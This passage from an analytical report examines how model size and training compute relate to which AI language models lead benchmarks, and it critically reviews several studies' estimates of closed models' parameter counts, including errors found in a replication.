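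These figures are rough because each half has only 61 models. Diminishing returns could explain the flatter slope, but so could measurement error, since random errors in an explanatory variable flatten a fitted line and the compute figures are least reliable for the largest models.

### Guesses about closed models

Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as the only source they knew of, for 16 models whose developers disclose little, including GPT-4.5. These estimates imply that GPT-4.5 took 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, more than 1,000 times as much as Kimi K2. Yet K2, released five months later, scores 140.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Either the estimate is far too high or a good training recipe can make up for an enormous difference in compute, and neither possibility supports the argument that compute decides who leads.

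Because the estimates were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without them. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the best model of the last period, with 73.2%. They report that compute contributed 1.5 to its lead over Llama 2 70B and shared methods contributed 0.7, while the developer and model effects reduced it by 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. They conclude that compute remains the main source of progress at the frontier.

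The rerun is less reassuring than that because its figures are inconsistent. Its table gives the total rise as 2.5, the same as in the main analysis, but the two scores imply a rise of 1.8 and the listed parts add up to only 1.2. The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8 FLOP, is also suspicious. With the model's 37 billion active parameters, training would have required some 280 trillion tokens to reach that figure, 18 times as many as Moonshot used for K2. With the total of 671 billion parameters, it would have required about 16 trillion. The study therefore seems to have used total parameters in the formula, which overstates compute by a factor of 18.

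If so, and if the slope stays the same, compute's contribution drops from 1.5 to 0.5, which is less than shared methods contribute and less than a third of the rise. The same mistake would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, which may be why its estimated advantage is so much smaller than Microsoft's. The claim that compute dominates at the frontier therefore looks doubtful for the open-weight models, whose size is public.

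### Reasoning models and the end of the sample

Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Including them hardly changed the share of overall variation that compute explained. It made progress at the frontier appear less dependent on training compute, although compute remained the largest factor.

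This omission matters more for the state of the art than for the average model. GPT-4.5 is the best model in the study's data, but when OpenAI released it in February 2025, it scored five points below o1, which had reached 142.7 on Epoch AI's index two months earlier. According to Epoch AI, the top score among reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year among the earlier models that answer directly. The study covers the period when leading models mostly answered directly, and it ends in March 2025, before the release of nearly all the models that have led since.

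Results were similar on a second test, MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. Compute accounted for 75% of the top model's performance in the first period and 73% in the last. Methods mattered somewhat more on this test. The shared improvement was equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, and the spread in efficiency between a developer's better and worse models grew from 41-fold to 186-fold. Mertens and colleagues suspect that some developers had focused on mathematics in particular.

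The study measures size by compute, so its results can't separate the effect of a bigger model from that of a longer training run. They leave open whether models with more parameters are more likely to be state of the art.

### Comparisons that count parameters

Studies that use parameter counts have far fewer models to work with, because the leading companies keep theirs secret. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026), in *JFinBench*, tested 12 recent models on 321 questions from Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. All the exams took place in 2026, after every training cutoff the developers had reported, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. Among the nine open-weight models, the correlation between score and total parameters was 0.82, where 1 would mean the points lie exactly on a rising line.

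Nine models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.96, and even that overstates the precision, because the two largest models are not independent. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by training Kimi K3 further, which raised the score from 79.9% to 83.4% while the size stayed at 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a bigger exception to the trend of larger models scoring higher. It scored 73.1%, at least 11 points more than three models with about twice as many parameters.

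The most common cause of wrong answers was missing knowledge, such as a rule of tax law that the model could not recall. This may be why total size matters here, since a model stores what it learned in its parameters. When Sugiura and colleagues let the models search the web and run calculations, all of them improved, and the weaker ones gained most. GLM 5.3 Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, went from 57.7% to 87.6%. Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large 4, each with about a trillion parameters, then had the two lowest scores of the nine. The ranking of all 12 models changed fairly little, but size evidently matters less when a model can look things up.

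Models with more parameters also did better in a study of a quite different ability. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open-weight models short stories in which one character puts an object in a box and another moves it to a basket. The first character sees the move in only some of the stories. The model has to predict where the first character will look, so it must track what that character believes as well as where the object is.

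They then related accuracy to the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and whether the developer had trained the model to follow instructions, all considered together. Only the number of parameters had a statistically significant effect, adding about 8 percentage points of accuracy for every tenfold increase. The three factors together explained 44% of the variation in accuracy. The best model was OLMo 2 13B, although the sample included a version of OLMo 2 more than twice its size. It scored 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people.

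This is one of the few results that separate the effect of parameter count from that of the amount of training text, but it can't show that the amount of text is unimportant. Developers often train all the models in a family on about the same number of tokens, so the models in the sample vary a lot in size but little in how much text they were trained on. They are also fairly small, and none is close to the state of the art.

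Other tests also show a loose connection between size and performance. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), which covers the most models, reports a rank correlation of 0.69 between total parameters and results on its own test for 103 models. In *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of whether models can operate particle physics software, larger models generally did better across 34 set-ups with a known parameter count. But two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.815 and 0.336. The weaker one was Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus. Microsoft was among the most efficient companies in Mertens and colleagues' data, so a company's efficiency on exam questions may not carry over to other work.

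Adding closed models to such a comparison is risky because their sizes have to be estimated. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, size and score had a correlation of 0.56 across 17 models, but three of the sizes were estimates for closed models. Without those three, no correlation with size was statistically significant. Size may still matter, since with 14 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to count as significant.

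### Many benchmarks on one scale

All these studies use a single test or a few, and a test that separates weak models tells strong ones apart poorly. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which assumes that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

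C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A model whose capability exceeds the difficulty by one unit scores 73% if α = 1 and 95% if α = 3.

A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model needed results on at least four benchmarks, but two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models tested on benchmarks from both sets. Because the scale has no natural unit or zero, Ho and colleagues fixed both with one common-sense test, WinoGrande. The published index rescales the result so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

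The calculation uses neither model size nor release date, so the index doesn't depend on any assumption about whether bigger models are better. It reduces each model to one number, which can only partly describe it. Anthropic's models tend to do better than their index predicts on software repair and worse on recognising where a photograph was taken, and Google's tend to do the reverse. The weighting of benchmarks is also somewhat arbitrary, since splitting one into two similar halves would double its influence without changing the questions.

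To relate capability to training compute F, Ho and colleagues used

C = k × ln(F) + b

where k measures the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the methods. Across all models with a compute estimate, k came out at 0.22. But newer models have usually had both more compute and better methods, and a single line through all of them credits compute with the effect of both.

Comparing models only within the same family removes most of that problem, because the developer used the same data and methods at every size. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. With that average, ten times the compute raises a model's score on the published index by about 9 points instead of 12. The slope across all models overstates the benefit by about 30%, so studies that use it understate how quickly the compute needed for a given capability has fallen.

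Mertens and colleagues use period effects to guard against the same error. Their periods are long, so models released late in a period may use better methods than those released early, but their estimates barely changed when they used quarters or a monthly trend instead. The family estimates are limited because they come from one company, with only four models per generation. It isn't clear why the estimate for Llama 3.1 was so low.

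Within the Llama 3.1 family, larger models score higher, but the gains shrink as size increases. Epoch AI's scores are 115.4 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 125.5 for the one with 70 billion and 129.0 for the one with 405 billion. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters, an almost ninefold increase, added about 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion, an almost sixfold increase, added 3.5.

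Models from different companies can perform similarly despite very large differences in size. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon-180B, and three weeks later the French company Mistral released a model 26 times smaller, with 7 billion parameters. Both score about 112, though the uncertainty around each score is several points. Release date can't explain why the smaller model did as well. Differences in data and training are the more likely reason, and they are large enough to make size a poor guide to choosing between any two models.

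### Fields where small models do well

The comparisons above all involve language models, and most use tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The evidence that bigger models perform better is weaker in several other fields. In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) plotted performance against size, memory or training time on six public benchmarks. They drew a curve through the 75th-percentile score at each size to show what a good model of that size could do.

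On most of the benchmarks, performance levelled off early as models grew. A model using about 1 GB of memory did well at outlining organs in medical scans. For finding objects in photographs, 0.7 GB (about 350 million parameters at the usual two bytes each) was enough. Understanding text was the exception and could take more than 20 GB. For tables of business data, decision-tree methods, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, predicted better than neural networks and trained faster.

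Varoquaux and colleagues also give examples from specific problems. Logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, did as well as deep learning at predicting whether epilepsy surgery would stop a patient's seizures. A robot that could serve food and do other household tasks relied on an image model with only 11 million parameters. They object to treating scale as the main route to progress everywhere, though they do not deny that it can help. They also point out that models of similar size differ as much as models of different sizes do. The large model-specific effects in Mertens and colleagues' data fit that observation.

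The curves are weaker evidence than they look. The medical challenge dates from 2023 and the data on tables from 2022, so larger models may have done better since. Few benchmarks record model size, and a curve through a handful of large models can flatten by chance. The plots also use ordinary scores, on which progress appears to slow as models approach the maximum. Some of the levelling-off might disappear if the plots used log-odds, as Mertens and colleagues did.

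More recent work on insurance supports the argument about tables. Richman (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models*, trained models to predict how many claims each holder of a motor insurance policy would make. Transformers gained little from extra parameters and sometimes got worse. More data did help. For the best group of networks, the error followed

error ≈ 0.28749 + 1.03 × N^−0.409

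where N is the number of rows of policy data. Doubling the data removed about a quarter of the error above the floor of 0.28749. By this formula, a model trained on a million rows is already within about 1.3% of that floor. Whether a driver has an accident in a given year is largely luck, so even a perfect model would have little room to improve.

Size still had some use, however. The transformers made better use of their parameters when Richman changed their design or gave them an extra training task. The study left out gradient boosting, the most popular tree-based method, so it doesn't test Varoquaux and colleagues' claim that trees do best.

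Model size can still matter in a narrow subject. Larger open-weight models generally did better at Japanese tax law, for example, because the exams require a great deal of stored knowledge. But insurance records have few columns and outcomes that depend heavily on chance, and medical researchers often have data on too few patients to train a large model without it memorising them. In these fields a small model can be the state of the art, and an organisation with good data can compete without the largest budget.

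### How models get into the data

The choice of sample can also distort the link between size and success. Epoch AI's list of notable models admits some for a record score and others for a high cost. By itself, this rule understates the advantage of spending more, because it leaves out cheap models with poor scores, which are much of the evidence that cheap models do worse.

Suppose 8 of 80 cheap models set a record, as do 10 of 20 expensive ones. The success rate is then 10% for cheap models and 50% for expensive ones. A database that includes only models with a record or a high cost will contain all 20 expensive models but only the 8 cheap ones that set a record. In that database, the success rate is 100% for cheap models and still 50% for expensive ones, so spending more appears to reduce the chance of a record. Epoch AI also includes models for other reasons, such as having over 1,000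 citations or a million monthly users. This adds some cheap models that set no record, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it.

Companies' choices, by contrast, make compute look more important than it is. A developer may decide not to release an expensive model that turns out to be disappointing. If none of the 10 expensive failures in the example were released, expensive models would appear to succeed every time. Developers also usually try new methods on small models and scale up the ones that work, so the largest models tend to have the best methods as well as the most compute. In a statistical comparison, some of the effect of those methods will look like an effect of compute.

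These problems affect the studies to different degrees. A little over half of the models behind Ho and colleagues' estimates are notable by Epoch AI's criteria. Mertens and colleagues drew mainly on a leaderboard of more than 4,000 models, including many cheap and mediocre ones, which largely avoids the problem in the example. But they could use only about a fifth as many models, because they needed an estimate of how much text each was trained on. Neither dataset includes the large models that companies trained but never released, so outsiders can't tell how much weaker the link between compute and scores would be with those models included.

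## How large the leading models have been, and how their size is estimated

Until 2023, the best model at any given time was usually the largest. Since then, smaller models have taken the lead at least once, and the leading companies have stopped publishing their models' sizes, so some of the sizes on record are estimates.

### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many. *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) examined the sizes of 238 notable models and found that GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier language model. In its data, the typical model's size grew by about a quarter each year until 2018 and about eightfold each year from then until 2022.

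Growth in model size was uneven. After GPT-3, researchers published many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and a fair number with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. When Villalobos and colleagues simulated steady growth with random variation, a gap this wide appeared among language models only about 2% of the time.

"Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" favours two explanations for the scarcity of language models with 20 to 70 billion parameters, neither with much confidence. The first is about memory. During training, the chips have to hold the parameters and the optimiser's running records for each of them, and a single machine with 8 or 16 chips had room for about 20 billion parameters. Larger models had to run across several machines, which took a lot of engineering, so a team that had done this work had good reason to go well beyond 20 billion.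 The second explanation is that GPT-3 had set the standard, and researchers who wanted to beat it mostly tried bigger models.

If imitation was part of the cause, larger models would have tended to set the records in these years even if smaller ones could have done as well. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, showed in March 2022 that a smaller model could, but it led only until the following month. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, then scored 69.3% on the MMLU exam questions, against Chinchilla's 67.6%.

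The largest models of the time by total parameters were mixtures of experts such as Google's Switch Transformer, which had more than a trillion. Villalobos and colleagues left mixtures out of part of their analysis because these models scale very differently from dense ones. They found no upward trend in size among the models above the gap.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without disclosing its size. The commonly cited figure of 1.8 trillion parameters comes from unofficial reports. If that figure is right, GPT-4 was about ten times larger than GPT-3, and the leading model was again among the largest anyone had built.

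### Smaller leaders in 2023 and 2024

By the end of 2024, the leading models had shrunk to about a tenth of GPT-4's size, according to *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an analysis for Epoch AI (Erdil, 2024). If they had kept growing at the rate seen between GPT-3 and GPT-4, they would have had about 8 trillion parameters by then.

Open-weight models are the strongest evidence because their sizes are public. Erdil names Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B, with 70 billion, as the best open-weight models of that December. Both outperformed the original GPT-4 on benchmarks. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was several times larger than either.

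Erdil estimated the size of closed models from their speed and price, which any customer can observe. To produce a token, the chips have to read the active parameters from memory, so a larger model takes longer per token. A provider can save money by reading the parameters once for many users' requests, but each user then waits longer. A model of a given size therefore has a curve of possible speeds and costs, on which faster answers cost more.

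Erdil plotted these curves for GPT-4 and for hypothetical scaled-down versions of it, assuming that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour. At that rate, a provider that charges $10 per million tokens must generate at least 300,000 tokens an hour on each chip, or 83 a second, to cover its hardware costs. Finally, Erdil looked for the version of GPT-4 that a provider could run at the observed speed and price and still make a profit.

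| Model | Tokens per second for one user | Price per million output tokens | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not given | $60 | 1.8 trillion (reported) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | at most about 55 | $30 | not estimated |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 | 100 to 150 | $10 | about 200 billion (estimate) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 60 | $15 | about 400 billion (estimate) |

Erdil warns that the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, and calls the Sonnet figure a guess. The provider's profit margin is unknown, and a company may cut prices because of competition rather than because its model is small. Still, GPT-4o was two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo at a third of the price, so it is unlikely to have been the larger model.

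### Why companies chose smaller models

The most important of Erdil's four reasons for the fall is probably demand. After ChatGPT, companies had far more users than they had planned for, and the cost of answering them made overtraining a small model worthwhile. Companies could also improve a small model by distillation, and Erdil thinks that both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from larger models.

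Another reason is that developers adopted the Chinchilla findings and moved compute from parameters to data. Test-time compute also favoured small models, because a slow model becomes tiresome to use if it writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees. Finally, companies had begun to train on text written by other models. Generating that text took compute, so they could use more compute per training token without adding parameters.

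These reasons all concern cost, speed or a better use of the same compute. They explain why a company would stop at 200 billion parameters, but they don't imply that a larger model, trained equally well, would have scored lower. The fall in parameter counts is therefore strong evidence that a model can lead without being the largest, but weak evidence that adding parameters had stopped improving models. Erdil expected the fall to end, because companies could switch to the Chinchilla rule only once and better chips would make larger models affordable to run.

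### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

Two companies built much larger models soon afterwards, but neither secured a lead. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and described it as its largest model so far, but did not disclose its size. The company charged developers $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 trailed o1, an earlier OpenAI model, on Epoch AI's index.

GPT-4.5's extra size probably helped, because its pre-training loss was lower than GPT-4o's. But o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o, which suggests that OpenAI built it on the same base model or a very similar one. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning apparently improved on that base more than the larger pre-training run did.

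Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, before it finished training the model. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active. Meta reported that it beat GPT-4.5 on several science and mathematics tests, and used it as a teacher model for two smaller Llama 4 models. Meta then postponed the release. By July 2026 the largest open-weight model from any company was still smaller than Behemoth, so Meta had evidently not released it.

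Outsiders never tested Behemoth, so it provides little evidence of how good a model of that size can be. But it is an example of the costly models that are missing from comparisons of released models.

### Erdil's forecasts

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models, due in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Two years later the forecast still cannot be scored, because GPT-4's size is unconfirmed and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of GPT-5 and Claude 4, which Erdil had named as typical of that generation. Behemoth was probably larger than GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 probably was too, judging by its price. Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, fewer than the 1.8 trillion reported for GPT-4.

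Erdil also gave a 60% chance that model sizes would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, a period ending in 2028. Moonshot, the one company whose model sizes are public throughout, is increasing them faster than that. Its largest model grew from 1.04 trillion parameters in July 2025 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026, a factor of 2.7. Three years at that rate would multiply the size by nearly 20.

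### The sizes disclosed in 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the largest 2026 model whose size is known. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Kimi K3*. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post (Kimi, 2026) that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 came third on the independent Artificial Analysis index with 57 points, behind Fable 5 with 60 and Sol with 59, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

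| Model | Total parameters | Position |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | largest open-weight model before K3, but not the best |
| GLM-5.2 | about 750 billion | best open-weight model in June 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | third overall in July 2026, first among open-weight models |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 2.4 trillion | second overall in July 2026, by Alibaba's own account |

Just before K3 appeared, the best open-weight model had less than half as many parameters as the largest. K3 then became both the largest and the best, scoring six points higher than GLM-5.2. Three days later, Alibaba introduced Qwen3.8-Max-Preview and said it trailed only Fable 5, which would put it ahead of the larger K3.

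Large models have not always performed well. Mistral Large 4, with about a trillion parameters, was among the weakest open-weight models in Sugiura and colleagues' finance exams when all of them had tools. DeepSeek sells a small model, V4 Flash, alongside its large one. *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026) lists V4 Flash as having 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active.

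Moonshot changed K3's design as well as its size, so K3's improvement over K2 does not show the effect of size alone. The company estimates that training efficiency rose about 2.5 times, so each unit of compute did more for K3 than for K2. Some of the design came from much smaller models. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), K3 arranges its attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, in almost the same pattern as Kimi-Linear-48B, a model 1/58 its size.

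K3 is also a useful check on outside estimates. Before Moonshot published the details, DeepLearning.AI estimated that the model had 50 billion active parameters. The true number was twice that, even though its total parameter count and the share of experts in use were already public.

Estimates of K3's size from its price and speed would have been further off. At launch, K3 generated 62 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens, almost exactly the speed and price of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. Erdil guessed that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters, and K3 has seven times as many. K3 presumably matched Sonnet's speed and price partly because it runs on newer chips and because Moonshot stores its parameters in a compact four-bit format.

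Most of the rest probably comes from the mixture-of-experts design. Speed depends mainly on the number of active parameters, and K3 uses fewer than 4% of its parameters for each token. Erdil's curves describe scaled-down copies of GPT-4, so they assume GPT-4's ratio of active to total parameters. A model with a lower ratio could be several times larger and run at the same speed.

### What Anthropic has said about its Mythos models

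Anthropic has not published a parameter count for Claude Fable 5, the model in first place when K3 appeared. When it released Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic described it as state of the art on nearly all the benchmarks tested and priced it at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with extra safeguards.

The only remark about size attributed to Anthropic comes from a draft the company accidentally exposed in March 2026. BeFreed's *Claude Mythos* (2026), a software company's blog post, quotes the draft as calling Mythos "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models". Anthropic has not published the sizes of the Opus models, so even if the quotation is accurate, it shows only that Mythos is larger than they are.

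In April Anthropic gave a few partners an early version, Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the data and methods used to train the model but does not give its size. On Anthropic's own index, its models' capability rose between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as it had before, depending on where one splits the trend. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by its human researchers and kept the details secret.

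That explanation was given in response to a question about whether AI had sped up the research, so it does not rule out that size contributed. Fable 5 costs less than half as much as Mythos Preview did. It may be a smaller model, Anthropic may have found cheaper ways to run it, or Anthropic may be accepting a lower margin.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

Another way to estimate a closed model's size is to test it on obscure facts, such as the year in which a minor university opened. A model can't work out such a fact as it might the answer to a mathematics problem, so the fact has to be stored in its parameters. Experiments suggest that a parameter holds only about two to four bits of factual information. The number of obscure facts a model can reproduce should therefore give a rough idea of how many parameters it has.

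*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) turned this idea into a test of 1,400 questions, with 200 in each of seven difficulty tiers. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. Most of the harder ones came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer scientists' publications. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a mid-level one asks for the founding year of National Pingtung University of Education. Many of the hardest name a little-known computer scientist and ask for their field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

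Li set the tiers with six models of increasing size, from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the fourth tier, for example, if the fourth model can answer it and the third cannot. Questions that none of the six can answer make up the top tier.

To turn scores into sizes, Li tested 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

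accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions) + 0.242

(The last constant is the one that Li's published estimates imply.) Ten times the parameters adds about 16 percentage points. For a closed model, one runs the formula backwards:

total parameters in billions = 10^((accuracy − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% correctly, which gives an estimate of about 4.7 trillion parameters. In the current version of the paper, Li gives a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, a factor of about 3.2 in either direction.

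Overall, the line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. When Li left out one open-weight model at a time and predicted its size from the rest, the typical error was a factor of 1.5. But some errors were much larger. The method put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its real size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at 18 billion. The wide range of model sizes also makes the fit look better than it is. Among the 41 mixtures of experts, the type most like today's large models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation and active parameters explain 41%.

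Using the formula in reverse to estimate size also magnifies small differences in accuracy. One percentage point changes the estimate by 16%, and ten points change it more than fourfold. A model's score can easily change by that much for reasons unrelated to its size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it reasoned before answering. On Li's line, that increase is equivalent to a model 12 times larger, although its parameters were the same.

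Refusals also lower a model's estimated size, because they count as not knowing the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its overall score was 21.5 points lower. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse, including many of Anthropic's, as lower limits.

The two methods can be compared on OpenAI's older models. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on Li's questions and GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 billion and 390 billion parameters. GPT-4o is smaller than GPT-4 by both methods, but by a factor of eight or nine in Erdil's estimate and 1.6 in Li's. Li's estimate for GPT-4 is also a third of the model's reported size. OpenAI's o3 scored 76.9%, which corresponds to 2.1 trillion parameters, more than five times the estimate for GPT-4o. Yet o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same pre-training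 loss. If OpenAI built both on the same base model, most of the estimated difference in size is not real.

### The replication

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had about 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread quickly online. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis from Li's published code and found two serious errors. Their corrected estimate was about 1.5 trillion.

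One error was in the scoring. The original test gave one point for a right answer, zero for a refusal and minus one for a wrong answer. Small models guess a lot, so their scores on hard tiers should have been well below zero. According to the paper, negative tier scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. This raised the average score of models with under a billion parameters from −0.39 to about 0.05, while models with over 500 billion gained only 0.06. Small models seemed closer to large ones than they were, so each extra point of accuracy appeared to require more additional parameters than it really did, and the size estimates for the best models became far too high.

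The other error was in the questions, about 9% of which had ambiguous or wrong answers. Most of these were in the hard tiers that separate the leading models. A quarter of the questions about researchers named someone who shared a name with another researcher. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes with that name.

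Benjamin and Lawrence present their figure of 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 as a sign that the method is too sensitive to its settings, not as the model's true size. Their corrections also reduced the share of variation explained by the line from 92% to 82%, before they removed any questions. They still think the basic idea is sound, and they confirmed that larger open-weight models correctly answer more questions about obscure facts.

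Li replied in the comments that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, without outside review. Li had also varied the penalty for wrong answers, whether to apply the floor at zero, and whether to fit all models or only mixtures. The resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li accepted that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

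The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, so no score can fall below zero and the floor on scores no longer has any effect. It also removes 89 flawed questions and gives ranges for its estimates. Its central estimate for GPT-5.5 is now 4.7 trillion parameters, about half the original figure and three times the replicators' figure. Li had got 7.6 trillion in the comments using the same no-penalty rule. Removing the flawed questions changed individual estimates by less than 5%, so other changes between the two versions must account for most of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion.

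### The size of today's leaders

Li's revised estimate for Claude Fable 5 is 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion, and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, at 2.4 trillion, fall within both this range and the one for GPT-5.5. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to show whether the best closed models are larger than the best open-weight ones, or to rank the closed models by size. GPT-5.5 has a higher central estimate than Fable 5, which performs better, but their ranges overlap almost completely.

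The true uncertainty is wider still, because Li had only two data points above one trillion parameters, the larger at 1.6 trillion, and the estimates for the leading models extend the line well past them. Testing K3 on the same questions would show whether the line still holds at 2.8 trillion. A closed model's speed and price would provide a different kind of evidence, since they depend mostly on active parameters, while recall of facts depends more on the total.

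Fable 5 probably has more than a trillion total parameters, because an ordinary model of GPT-4o's estimated size would know far fewer obscure facts. Anthropic's models also refuse to answer often, which would if anything make them look smaller than they are. If so, the leading models have grown again since 2024. This is a weaker conclusion than the exact figures in circulation suggest, and it does not establish that Fable 5 was the largest model of its time. Li's paper has no estimates for the leaders since then, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

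## How soon smaller and cheaper models catch up

A lead that comes from size matters less if a smaller model soon matches it. Smaller models have matched earlier leaders on tests of reasoning and coding within months, but they have hardly gained on larger models in recalling obscure facts.

### The densing law

The best-known estimate of how fast small models improve comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. The group, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, calls a model's ability per parameter its capability density:

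density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a model from a standard reference series would need to match its score. A model with 4 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

To find the effective number, Xiao and colleagues trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted a formula like Chinchilla's to their loss on the answers to test questions. They fitted a second curve to stronger models to convert loss into test scores. Using both curves in reverse, they convert any model's score into the size a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to match it.

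They did this for 29 open-weight models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, and the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. The line through the densest models at each date was

ln(highest density) = 0.0073 × days + constant

so density doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. A later version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold a year.

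Benjamin and Lawrence, who replicated Li's work on obscure facts, find the law suspect because, they say, it rests on tiny in-house models and ignores obvious confounders. They also ask why it counts parameters rather than compute, since density would rise if developers just spent more compute on small models.

The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts the same loss for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens as for one with 23 billion trained on 1 trillion. The smaller model would therefore have a density of 2.9 without any improvement in method, but would take five times as much compute to train. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to more and better data. Longer training probably explains part of the increase from below 0.1 to 3, but it can't explain all of it. The part it does explain makes models cheaper to run but more expensive to build.

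Some of the increase may also come from developers training models on test-like questions, a problem Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. Their own group made MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the two models they name as reaching a density of 3.

The law's fitted line describes how good the most efficient models are for their size, and those were small models, well short of the state of the art. The two models with a density of 3 had 4 and 9 billion parameters, so they matched reference models with about 12 and 27 billion. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models in the sample, did not have the highest density. The evidence therefore doesn't support the common summary of the law, that a model half the size can match the state of the art after three and a half months.

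### Why facts take up room

Li tested the law on the obscure-fact questions he had used to estimate the sizes of closed models. He took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

accuracy = constant + a × log₁₀(parameters) + b × months

If the densing law held for these questions, accuracy at a given size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. It rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Even the top of that interval is only equivalent to the gain from making models 1.8 times larger each year, compared with 11 times under the law.

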